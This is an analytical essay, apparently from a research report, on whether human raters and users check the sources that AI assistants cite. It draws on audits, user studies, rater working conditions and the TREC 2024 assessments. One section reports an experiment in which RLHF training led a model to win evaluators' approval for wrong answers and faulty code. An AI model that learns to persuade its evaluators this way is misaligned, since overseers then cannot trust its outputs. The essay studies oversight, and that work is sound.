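For the EBU and BBC audit, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists reviewed 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated qualities including accuracy, context and whether the sources supported the claims.

Journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%. Therefore, at least 11% of answers had a significant sourcing problem but no significant inaccuracy. A rater who checked only for significant inaccuracies would have had no reason to reject these answers.

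The journalists could identify some sourcing failures without reading a source, though. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and 42% of its answers contained no direct link to a source. Those answers without links make up about a third of all the significant sourcing failures in the audit. The other three assistants together had significant sourcing problems in 18% of their answers, or 47% if lesser problems are included.

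The wording of the prompts may have added to Gemini's failures. Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's sources where possible, and Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. The broadcasters also had a stake in the results, since the audit concerned how AI companies use their work. To limit errors, their project teams reviewed every significant problem the journalists had reported. This review should have removed false alarms, but it was less likely to find problems the journalists had missed.

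Some of the errors that raters could find only by reading the sources were blatant. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes an answer in which ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although the page it cited reported that he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. In another answer, ChatGPT gave detailed figures on Chinese exports, many of which appeared in neither of its sources. The Swiss broadcaster SRF said that its journalist found it nearly impossible to tell whether the figures were true. A rater could catch the error about the pope by glancing at the cited page, but would have to search both sources to establish that the export figures were missing.

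The audit doesn't report how long the reviews took, and the journalists didn't give an overall verdict before looking at the sources. The 271 reviewers each checked about 11 answers, including some to local questions, which is a light load compared with what WebGPT's busiest contractors handled.

#### Google's AI Overviews

Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. One model judged whether each overview was correct, and another judged whether the cited passages supported every claim in it. Oumi ran the test before and after Google upgraded the model behind the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the *New York Times* article, gives both sets of results. The last column below is the product of the first two.

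| Model behind the overviews | Correct | Correct answers without full support | Correct but not fully supported, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2, October 2025 | 85% | 37% | 31% |
| Gemini 3, February 2026 | 91% | 56% | 51% |

The middle column approximates the overturn rate of a hypothetical rater who knows the right answer, approves every overview that gives it, and then checks the sources perfectly. With the newer model, this rater would approve more overviews on first reading and overturn a larger share of them. But an overview can answer the question correctly and still lack full support because the sources don't back something else it says. Many of the rejections could therefore be over side details that a real rater would forgive.

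The support figures may also understate how often the sources back the overviews. Oumi's model was given only the passages that Google's links highlighted, so it couldn't find support elsewhere on the page. A person checked the model's verdicts on a sample of 25 accurate overviews. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Those objections apply more to the size of the failure rate than to its rise, since both rounds used the same questions.

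One of the overviews shows how hard it can be for a human rater to judge whether a source supports a claim. Google said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but it opened in May 1986. Google cited a Facebook post that gave no opening date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. A rater who searched the Wikipedia article for "1987" would find apparent support. Liu and colleagues had given their raters a separate option for pages that both support and refute a statement, but a rater would have to read past the first match to know that it applied.

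## What people do when checking is optional

Unlike most readers of cited answers, the raters and journalists in those audits had to compare answers with their sources. A rule requiring this would add little if people already opened most sources unprompted, so the baseline for judging it is how often people check when they don't have to.

### How often people check

In an experiment at the University of Notre Dame, Ding, Facciani and colleagues counted how often participants chose to check citations (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid each a flat $2. Participants typed in ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT answered each in at most three sentences. The answers had no citations, one or five, depending on the participant's group. Participants then rated how much they trusted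 each answer on a ten-point scale.

Citations appeared as bracketed numbers. Moving the mouse over a number revealed the source's web address and counted as a check, even if the participant did so by accident or never opened the source. By this generous standard, participants still checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%.

Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42%) checked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to check every answer, about 64% would have checked at least once in ten answers, so some people evidently check much more than others. Of the 101 people with five citations, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 with only one. Five citations give people more to be curious about, but people are also more likely to touch one with the mouse by accident.

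People using a search engine in daily life click on cited sources even less. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed a month of browsing by 900 US adults for the Pew Research Center. About 18% of their Google searches in March 2025 produced an AI Overview, and they clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to those pages. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three cited sources and collected the overviews in April, when Google may have cited different pages. People also clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, and some may have done so to check the overview. On pages without an overview, they clicked on a result in 15% of visits.

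Neither group had to judge whether answers were accurate. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 undergraduates a task closer to a rater's. They told the students to study answers from nine AI systems and evaluate their accuracy, but gave no instructions about references. Hover and click rates were highest for ChatGPT's references, at about 22% and 12%. It is unclear whether these rates are per answer or per reference. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so a 12% click rate per reference would mean about one click per answer.

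The most active checkers were experts who were encouraged to click. For *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) held 90-minute video sessions with 21 technical experts. Each used Google and one AI search engine (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat) while thinking aloud. They hovered over about two citations per AI answer and clicked on about one. On Google they hovered over 12 links and clicked on four. The comparison is uneven because the AI engines cited only three sources per answer on average, and Google users often have to open a page to find an answer.

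All 21 experts complained that some citations didn't support the statements they were attached to. Still, one of them said, "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it."

| People | Task | What counted as a check | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults in Pew's panel | Everyday Google searches | Clicking on one of the first three cited sources | About 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview |
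| 197 Prolific participants | Rating their trust in answers | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| 12 students | Judging accuracy | Clicking on a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, less for other systems |
| 21 experts | Thinking aloud, with encouragement to click | Clicking on a citation | About one click per answer |

People seem to check more when the task is closer to evaluation, but the studies counted different actions, so the ranking is only suggestive.

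The design of the page also affects how often people click. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), Prolific participants wrote essays with a chatbot's help, and most never clicked on a source. They clicked 0.32 times on average when hovering showed a card with details of the source, and 0.85 times when they had to expand a list to see those details. The card may have told them enough, or reading it may have made them feel they had checked the source when they hadn't. *Seeing to Think* (2026) compared four citation designs with 372 participants. The design changed how they engaged with sources, but their essays contained about 5.4 or 5.5 citations on average with all four designs.

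People can become more or less likely to look at sources as they gain experience with a tool. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied logs from Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's research assistant. In Asta's question-answering tool, clicking on a citation opens a card with excerpts from the paper. The rate of these clicks rose by 27% in relative terms between a user's first and fourth queries. In Asta's paper-finding tool, clicks through to the papers fell by 24% over the same period, apparently because users found enough information in the list of results.

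### Do people check because they already doubt the answer?

Participants in the Notre Dame experiment gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations because participants rated each answer only once, after any check. Ding and colleagues favor the second explanation. They draw on a theory of trust as "anti-monitoring", which holds that people monitor what they distrust, and their statistical analysis uses trust to predict checking.

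One of the paper's results fits the reading that doubt came before the check. People who had found a random citation did not give significantly lower ratings to the next few answers, as they might have if the discovery had shaken their trust in the chatbot. But they may have judged each answer separately. A better test would look only at answers people checked and compare their trust in those with valid citations and those with random ones. Earlier doubt should lower trust equally in both cases, while discovering an irrelevant source should lower it only for random citations. The paper's regressions don't make this comparison.

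Venkit and colleagues provide better evidence that doubt leads to checking. They asked the experts for their opinions on debate topics, such as whether zoos should exist, then had them search for arguments that either matched or opposed those opinions.

| Question | Citations hovered over | Citations clicked on |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the expert's opinion | 1.08 | 0.48 |
| Opposed the expert's opinion | 2.95 | 1.72 |

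The researchers alternated between the two kinds of question and recorded the opinions before anyone saw an answer, so the extra checking can't have caused the disagreement.

Reading a source can also lower approval, as the experiment by Irons and colleagues suggests, so both effects probably operate when checking is optional.

Raters who open sources only when an answer seems doubtful will miss bad citations in answers that sound right or match their own views. Training a model on their verdicts would be most likely to reward faulty citations in those answers. Under the checking rule, raters don't choose which answers to check, so they could find faults that voluntary checkers would miss, even if the total number of checks didn't increase.

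### Random citations compared with valid ones and with none

The Notre Dame experiment also tested whether a citation has to be relevant to raise trust, using "valid" and random citations. For the valid ones, software searched Google for pages relevant to ChatGPT's answer after it was written, then attached the top result or the top five. The procedure didn't test whether those pages supported the answer. The random citations were web addresses from searches for other participants' questions.

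Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. A regression that allowed for age, education and other characteristics separated valid citations from random ones:

| Comparison | Difference in trust (ten-point scale) | Did the researchers test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid citations against none | +0.39 | Yes, significant |
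| Random citations against valid ones | −0.27 | Yes, significant |
| Random citations against none | +0.13 | No |

The last figure is the sum of the other two (0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126). The group sizes and the spread of ratings suggest a standard error of about 0.1, so a gap of 0.13 could easily be due to chance. Yet according to the paper's abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random. The only direct test showed no significant difference between answers whose random citations people had checked (7.55 on average) and answers without citations (7.73; p = 0.38). That comparison is also biased against random citations, because people who check citations tend to be those who already have doubts.

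The lower trust in random citations is puzzling too. Random and valid citations looked the same until someone moved the mouse over them, which happened on about one answer in ten. Trust in those answers would have had to fall by more than two points to lower the average by 0.27. But the checked answers with random citations scored only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations.

Ding and colleagues assigned citation types to people, not to single answers, so the gap between the two groups may reflect differences between the people in them. Their regression also treats one person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all the differences look more certain than they are.

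*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run in March and April 2024 with 4,927 US participants from Prolific. Li and Aral collected nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines, and had participants rate them on seven-point scales. A randomly chosen group of 785 people saw clickable references with the answers. The references raised trust by a small but statistically significant 0.09 points compared with the same answers without references.

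For this group, Li and Aral also replaced one reference with a bad one in some of the answers. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. But most of the bad references were broken links, and each answer kept its other references. Only two of the seven altered answers had a bad link that led to a working but irrelevant page, the kind of fault that raters can find only by reading the source. For those two answers, the estimated change in trust was −0.009 points, with a standard error of 0.066. That result is compatible with a real fall of 0.13, which would be larger than the whole benefit of having references. The experiment provides no evidence that people noticed irrelevant pages, but it can't rule out a reaction large enough to matter.

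The clicks in this experiment give another estimate of how often people check voluntarily. Li and Aral counted every click on a page, including those on the rating questions, so the totals are a poor measure of checking. But the group with references made 0.33 more clicks per answer than the group without, or about one extra click for every three answers. Because references were assigned at random, most of the extra clicks were probably on the links. People with references also spent 5.9 seconds longer on each answer. Even if they spent all of that time on the pages they opened, that is only 18 seconds per extra click.

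In Li and Aral's experiment, both differences shrank as participants worked through the nine answers. Ding and colleagues found no such decline over ten questions, perhaps because their participants had chosen the questions themselves. Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, so they may behave more like Li and Aral's participants.

### Search Arena: preferences instead of trust

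Developers train reward models on people's choices between answers rather than on trust ratings. Search Arena, a public website that Miroyan and colleagues launched in March 2025, collects such choices. A user asks a question, receives answers from two unnamed AI models that can search the web, and votes for the better one. In seven weeks the site gathered 12,652 votes on 13 models.

The researchers analyzed the votes with the formula that reward models commonly use, known as the Bradley-Terry model. They gave each AI model a strength $s$ in place of a score for each answer, and added terms for features of the two answers:

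$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \beta_k d_k\Big)$$

Here $d_k$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $k$, such as the number of citations, and $\beta_k$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The formula accounts for the models' strengths, so a citation coefficient doesn't simply reflect better models citing more. The differences are normalized, so one unit is not one citation. The last column below gives the chance that an answer wins if it leads by one unit in that feature and is otherwise evenly matched.

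| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claims | 0.285 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict their claims | Not significant | – |

The association between votes and the total number of citations was strongest for questions that asked for analysis. It wasn't significant for requests for guidance, such as help with debugging.

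Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, sorted the citations into supporting and irrelevant ones, and people validated a subset of its labels. Miroyan and colleagues took about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request and downloaded the cited pages, over 20,000 documents in all. Gemini then split each answer into claims paired with their citations, read the page for each pair and labeled it support, contradict or irrelevant.

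The labels did not include partial support. When the researchers inspected the "irrelevant" cases, they found some invented connections, but also sources on related subjects and claims that differed subtly from the page. A voter might reasonably find a related page useful even if it doesn't prove the claim. That citation would still fail the checking rule, so the votes and the rule measure different things.

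Length may also explain part of the result, because voters preferred longer answers, and longer answers have room for more citations of every kind. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. An experiment could control for length by giving voters the same answer with either supporting or irrelevant citations.

The votes suggest that people notice where citations come from. Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or out of date for recent news. But voters can see a site's name without opening the page, and the published data include votes and conversations but no record of which sources voters opened. Voters may have skipped the sources, or read them and cared more about other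 qualities of the answer.

### How well do these users predict paid raters?

Pay alone evidently doesn't make people check. Participants in the studies by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral earned a fixed sum however many sources they looked at, so checking only lengthened the task. A rating job adds instructions, training and sometimes audits, which should increase checking. WebGPT's contractors had training and hourly pay, but nobody knows how often they completed the optional steps. Raters also work through far more answers than participants in a short experiment, often against a deadline.

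Raters may also know less about the subject than the people in these studies. Search Arena's voters asked their own questions and knew what they wanted, and the experts in the study by Venkit and colleagues asked questions from their own fields. They can sometimes spot a false claim without opening a source. A rater who gets a stranger's question about defibrillators or Swiss watches depends more on the source, so skipping it does more damage.

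Surveys suggest that people with a professional duty to evaluate don't always check either. In *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they don't thoroughly check the references in papers they review, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Reviewers have many other things to judge, as do raters who must give an overall verdict. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI tool for literature reviews said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. The share who would actually skip the checks is probably higher, since some people who intend to check don't.

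If raters had similar habits, training would still reward empty citations in the invented example from the start. Suppose raters check one cited answer in ten, about the rate at which the Notre Dame participants hovered over a citation, and notice 80% of the empty citations they check. They would catch 8% of all empty citations. An answer with an empty citation would beat an uncited answer in about 67% of comparisons, down from 73% if raters never check. To lower that to 50%, raters would have to check about 40% of cited answers, four times the voluntary rate.

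## Whether raters comply: deadlines, pay and proof of checking

An employer can require paid raters to check cited sources, a step most volunteers skip. Whether raters comply depends on how much time they have, what they lose by taking longer, and whether anyone can tell if they skipped the check. Google's contractors are the best-documented commercial case, although most of the evidence comes from workers' accounts and internal documents.

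### Google's contracted raters

Google gets its raters through outside companies such as GlobalLogic, Telus, Appen and Accenture. The Nation (2025) published an estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) draws on interviews with six of the contractors and on documents shared with Bloomberg. Some contractors earned as little as $14 an hour, and they could have as little as three minutes to audit an answer. They judged answers on specialized subjects, such as medication doses and state laws, in which they had no expertise.

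The instructions required much less than the checking rule does. Raters had to look for misleading content "based on your current knowledge or quick web search". When they judged helpfulness, they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". One sample answer dated Michael Jackson's film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and the guidelines classed the mistake as minor. Raters often had to say whether an answer contained verifiable evidence, but no rule required them to open its sources, so a rater who approved a helpful answer without doing so may have been following the instructions exactly.

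Google replied that some of the workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. It also said that ratings "don't directly impact the output" of its models. Ratings can still affect a model indirectly, through a reward model. Google added that its suppliers, as the employers, set pay and hours. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater who had written to Congress about the deadlines, said an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Google disputed this.

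Workers made similar complaints two years later. The Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025, and interviewed 15 of them, for the report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Respondents' median pay was $15 an hour. About 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A contractor on Google projects described fact-checking all day with five minutes per task. The union recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, not all of which served Google.

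Some workers also earn less per hour if they work carefully. A Telus worker described having five minutes to review a video and getting no pay for any time beyond that. At $14 an hour, a rater who takes ten minutes over such a task effectively earns $7 an hour. Raters can honestly avoid the unpaid time by skipping the task or passing it on, and a third of respondents said they did this frequently every week because of the time limits. If raters mostly skip long answers with many sources, the answers that most need checking will be underrepresented in the ratings.

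Google changed its policy on specialist content in late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Instead of encouraging raters to pass answers they lacked the expertise to judge to someone else, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who can't follow a cited medical paper may therefore still have to rate the answer that cites it.

Job insecurity adds to the pressure. More than 200 contractors on Google's AI projects lost their jobs without warning in 2025, according to a WIRED report cited in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025). One rater told the union that the person in charge of Google rating projects had warned staff to work faster or lose their jobs.

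Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (October 2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people with full-time jobs who rate answers in their off-hours. The time Google's raters now get per answer does not appear to be public.

### What fits into three or five minutes

The studies described earlier show how long similar work takes when nobody imposes a tight deadline.

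| Raters | What they judged | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Google contractors, 2023 | One answer | 3 allowed, at the shortest |
| A fact-checker on Google projects, 2025 | One task | 5 allowed |
| AIS annotators at their fastest | One news summary, with the article beside it | 4.4 taken |
| Raters in the audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang | One answer and its cited pages | About 4 taken |
| WebGPT's raters | Two answers with saved extracts | About 10 taken |

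Three minutes could be enough to check a short answer with one or two sources, but not the ChatGPT answers that Ouyang and Narechania's students evaluated, which had 9.5 references on average. A rater who opened them all would have 19 seconds for each, with no time left to read the answer. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people took about 46 seconds to check one answer against a whole article. At that speed, checking nine or ten sources would take about seven minutes.

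Long answers can use up most of a rater's time before the rater opens a source. A former worker for the AI training platform Outlier told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about essay-length tasks with a five-minute target that included writing feedback. At 250 words a minute, reading a 1,000-word answer takes four of those five minutes.

### Evaluators who used all their time and still approved wrong answers

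The 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that time pressure is only part of the problem. Its evaluators had better conditions than Google's contractors. For each question about a passage, they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, or $30 to $60 an hour if they did the three-minute tasks without a break. They used the full three minutes on average, both before and after the model was trained to win approval. But a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so they could read only about a fifth of it.

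The rise in wrong approvals described earlier came from training with a reward model built for this task. Training with a general reward model, based on votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, had a similar effect.

| Task | Time limit | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
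| Computer programs | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the programming task, evaluators could write their own tests and run the code. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so an employer who looked only at time and activity would have judged them diligent. But they made more mistakes on these programs, and some of the faulty ones passed every test the evaluator had written.

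The experiment had no group without a time limit, so it can't show how many of the wrong approvals were due to haste.

Later work has cast doubt on the training half of the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the stories. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could gain reward only by sounding convincing. The original team replied that limited information was part of the design, but their paper does not mention it.

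Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, though it had barely changed in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the older model or on other details of the setup. They did not test the task-specific reward model or repeat the human evaluations.

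The evaluators' mistakes are still informative, because the evaluators approved the wrong answers even though they had the passage. How readily ordinary training produces such persuasive answers is now in doubt.

### Five ways to make checking visible

An employer who wants raters to open sources needs some evidence that they did. Each of the common kinds has a loophole.

| Evidence | What it shows | How a rater can produce it without reading |
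|---|---|---|
| Logged clicks and time | The rater had the page open | Open the page and wait |
| Pasted passage | The rater submitted text from the page | Search for a keyword, or ask a language model for a passage |
| Written justification | The rater submitted a reason | Write something generic, or ask a language model |
| Verdict on a planted unsupported citation | The rater rejected a known fault | Reject every citation, or learn to recognize the plants |
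| Second rater's audit | Two people reached the same verdict | Guess the most common verdict |

#### Logs

Logs show skipped checks more reliably than completed ones. A rater who never opened a long report, or closed it after two seconds, didn't check it. A ten-minute visit is weak evidence of checking, because the rater may have been doing something else. Logs still give an upper limit on the compliance rate with almost no effort.

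Researchers already use this kind of evidence to screen data. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Among the 44 who had noticed workers using language models, 28 named unusually fast completion as a sign. A fast finish may have other causes, but it is a good reason to check the work more closely.

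#### Pasted passages and written justifications

A pasted passage is easier to verify than a log, because software can confirm that the words appear on the page and an auditor can judge in seconds whether they support the claim. The weakness, as in the audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang, is that a rater who finds "no support" has nothing to paste. An employer could require the closest passage the rater found in those cases, but this would add time to the answers that are already slowest to check.

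Written justifications are weaker proof of checking than they appear. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. On one trial in five, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. The explanations they wrote for these answers were indistinguishable in length and timing from those they wrote for their real choices.

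One participant had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, as "specific and accurate". People can evidently write a sincere justification for a verdict they never reached, so a plausible justification is poor evidence of how a rater decided. The experiment did not involve sources, though, and a justification would be harder to improvise if it had to name the supporting sentence.

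#### Planted unsupported citations

An employer can mix answers with known faults into a rater's normal work and count how many the rater catches. If the fault is a bad citation, it has to look sound until the rater opens the source. The usual version of this test, the attention check, is much easier to pass, and passing only shows that someone or something read the item. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), each batch of 30 posts included three items that told the participant which label to pick, and the researchers excluded the annotations of anyone who failed two of them.

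Suppose an employer applied the same two-out-of-three rule to planted citations, and raters noticed 80% of the faults in the sources they checked, as in the invented example at the start.

| Rater | Planted faults caught | Chance of exclusion per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every source | 80% | 10% |
| Checks half | 40% | 65% |
| Checks none | 0% | 100% |

Three planted bad citations are too few to judge one rater fairly, since the rule would exclude a conscientious rater from one batch in ten. Over 50, the first rater would catch about 40 and the second about 20, a difference too large to explain by chance. The employer also needs to plant some sound citations that look doubtful, or a rater could pass by rejecting everything.

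DeepMind's evaluation of GopherCite did something similar to planting unsupported citations. It included random quotations, which raters nearly always rejected. Commercial vendors also have systems that could be used for this. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company scores raters every week on quality-control tasks, although it isn't known whether any contain an unsupported citation. Neither example shows whether raters open more sources when they know that some citations are planted.

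#### Audits by a second rater

An auditor who sees only a correct approval can't tell whether the rater checked the source or got lucky. Suppose one cited answer in four is faulty and an auditor re-examines 4% of verdicts, about the share in the AIS audit of conversational answers. A rater who approves without looking is wrong a quarter of the time, so each skipped source has a 1% chance of leading to a detected error. After 100 skipped sources, the rater still has a 37% chance of not being caught. If the employer used that 4% of tasks for planted faults instead, that chance would fall to about 2%.

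Audits can also penalize raters unfairly. A former Outlier worker with business expertise described being marked down by a reviewer with no such expertise, then having to appeal. Raters in such a system may learn to predict the reviewer's verdict instead of reading the source.

### Raters who hand the work to a language model

A language model can produce both passages and justifications in seconds. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) used keystrokes and a text classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarizing task. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated about 30% for a similar task. That share fell by about half when researchers asked workers not to use language models and made it harder to do so, for instance by disabling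 copy and paste.

Newer figures vary widely by platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025 and logged their keystrokes, pasting and browser tab switches. Under 10% of participants on Prolific appeared to use a language model for a written answer, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98% for earlier work, so screening for a good record did not prevent model use. The study had no independent proof of who used a model, and it counted people who used one only to polish their grammar.

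Xu and Malkin asked a group on Prolific not to use AI and found no sign that anyone had used it, but AI use on Prolific was already low. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the use of language models but also made the data worse. Workers who can't paste a model's answer may write a careless one themselves.

Disabling copy and paste would also prevent raters from pasting supporting passages. The software in *Whose Assessment of Distress?* flagged participants who selected and copied text. If raters were required to paste evidence, the same check would flag every honest rater. An employer would have to allow copying from the source to the rating form while watching for text pasted from elsewhere.

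These studies measured writing, and people may be less inclined to consult a model when they only have to tick a box. Requiring long written justifications is therefore risky, because it could encourage raters to use the models their employer wants to exclude. If a rater hands over the whole task, the rating records a model's judgment under a person's name. Standard attention checks won't reveal this, because language models pass them. A planted citation might also fail to reveal it if the model can read the cited page.

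Many researchers have no settled response to workers who use language models. Of the 44 in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had seen this happen, 25 excluded the affected answers, 17 rejected the submissions and 13 took no action. Penalizing workers is risky when the evidence is a fluent style or a quick finish, since honest workers can also be fluent and fast.

### Peer review as a comparison

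Peer reviewers are experts who agreed to evaluate a text, and they usually have weeks rather than minutes to do it. Most still don't check references thoroughly, according to the *GhostCite* survey. Authors are no more reliable, as 41.5% admitted copying reference entries without checking them. Each group can assume that the other has checked, and a rater whose verdicts go to an auditor may likewise assume that the auditor will check.

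Some of the failures ended up in published papers. The researchers' software compared 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers on AI and computer security with bibliographic databases and flagged 2,530 it could not match. People checked these and confirmed that 739, in 604 papers, were invalid.

Sixteen people took about a month to do the manual check, covering roughly 160 citations each. They checked only whether each cited work existed as described. The checking rule also requires reading the work, and a typical paper has 30 to 50 references. Reviewers who neglect this are therefore responding partly rationally to the workload, much like raters with five minutes per task. About 70% of respondents strongly supported automated checks. These can find invented references, but matching titles alone cannot identify a real reference that fails to support its claim.

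### Would a developer notice that raters had stopped checking?

Developers often test a reward model by how well it predicts raters' choices. Wu trained two small reward models on human preferences after reversing some of the choices. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop developers could easily miss. The average gap in score between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of choices were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

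Reversing the choices on the 30% of pairs that were easiest to tell apart left most of the signal intact, while reversing them on the hardest 30% nearly destroyed it. Two answers that differ only in whether a citation supports its claim look the same to a rater who skips the source, so errors from skipped checks probably fall among the hard pairs. Real raters who skip sources would choose at random or judge by appearance rather than reverse every choice, so the damage may be smaller than in the experiment.

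A developer who tests the reward model on verdicts from the same raters is even less likely to notice the problem, because the raters also reached those verdicts without checking the sources.

No AI laboratory is known to have published a compliance rate for its own raters. Some vendors already collect part of the necessary data by timing each task and scoring raters on quality-control items. A log of opened sources would put an upper limit on the rate, and planting faulty citations would show how many of them raters catch.

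## Raters who start from a model's verdict: TREC and long research reports

Even raters who want to follow the checking rule would struggle with the reports that AI research tools now write, which can run to many pages and cite dozens of sources. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepFact* that one report can contain hundreds of claims and that a single difficult claim can take hours to verify. At 73 seconds per claim, the fastest pace of Google's AIS annotators on short conversational answers, 200 claims would take about four hours. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that people stayed focused for the first several claims and then got worse at checking.

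Employers can reduce the work by having a model compare each claim with its source first. The rater then confirms or corrects the model's verdict. But raters may accept the verdict without reading the source, just as they might accept a citation unchecked.

### TREC 2024: judging with and without a model's label

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests search systems on shared tasks. In 2024 one of its tracks covered retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages and writes an answer that cites them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model judgments of the citations in 45 sets of answers to 36 queries.

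A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, and judging them all would have cost too much, so the assessors judged only the first one cited. This is less than the checking rule requires, and it can underrate a sentence whose support is spread over several passages. The passages were short, typically 500 to 1,000 characters, and assessors saw the text without opening a page. They chose between full, partial and no support, the same three labels as in the audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang.

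OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled the same pairs of sentences and passages, without giving reasons. For 22 queries (6,742 judgments), NIST's assessors worked from scratch. For the other 14 (4,165 judgments), they saw GPT-4o's label and could keep or change it. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% when they saw its label. Corrected for chance, agreement rose from about 0.33 to about 0.57. If only full support counts as a pass, as under the checking rule, the share of matching labels rose from 74% to 82%.

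### Did the label help the assessors, or did they defer to it?

Agreement may have risen because the label made assessors look again and notice something they had missed, or because adopting the label was easier than disputing it.

Assessors working from scratch disagreed with GPT-4o on 44% of items, and those who saw its label disagreed on 28%, a relative drop of about 37%. One way to test for deference is to calculate what would have happened if assessors had copied GPT-4o's label on a random 37% of items and judged the rest as before. The table does this with the detailed results in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same study. Each percentage is a share of the items that GPT-4o gave the label in the first column.

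| GPT-4o's label | Assessor's label | From scratch | Expected with 37% copied | With GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 66% | 78% | 76% |
| Full | Partial | 21% | 13% | 11% |
| Full | None | 13% | 8% | 13% |
| Partial | Full | 25% | 16% | 15% |
| Partial | Partial | 33% | 58% | 59% |
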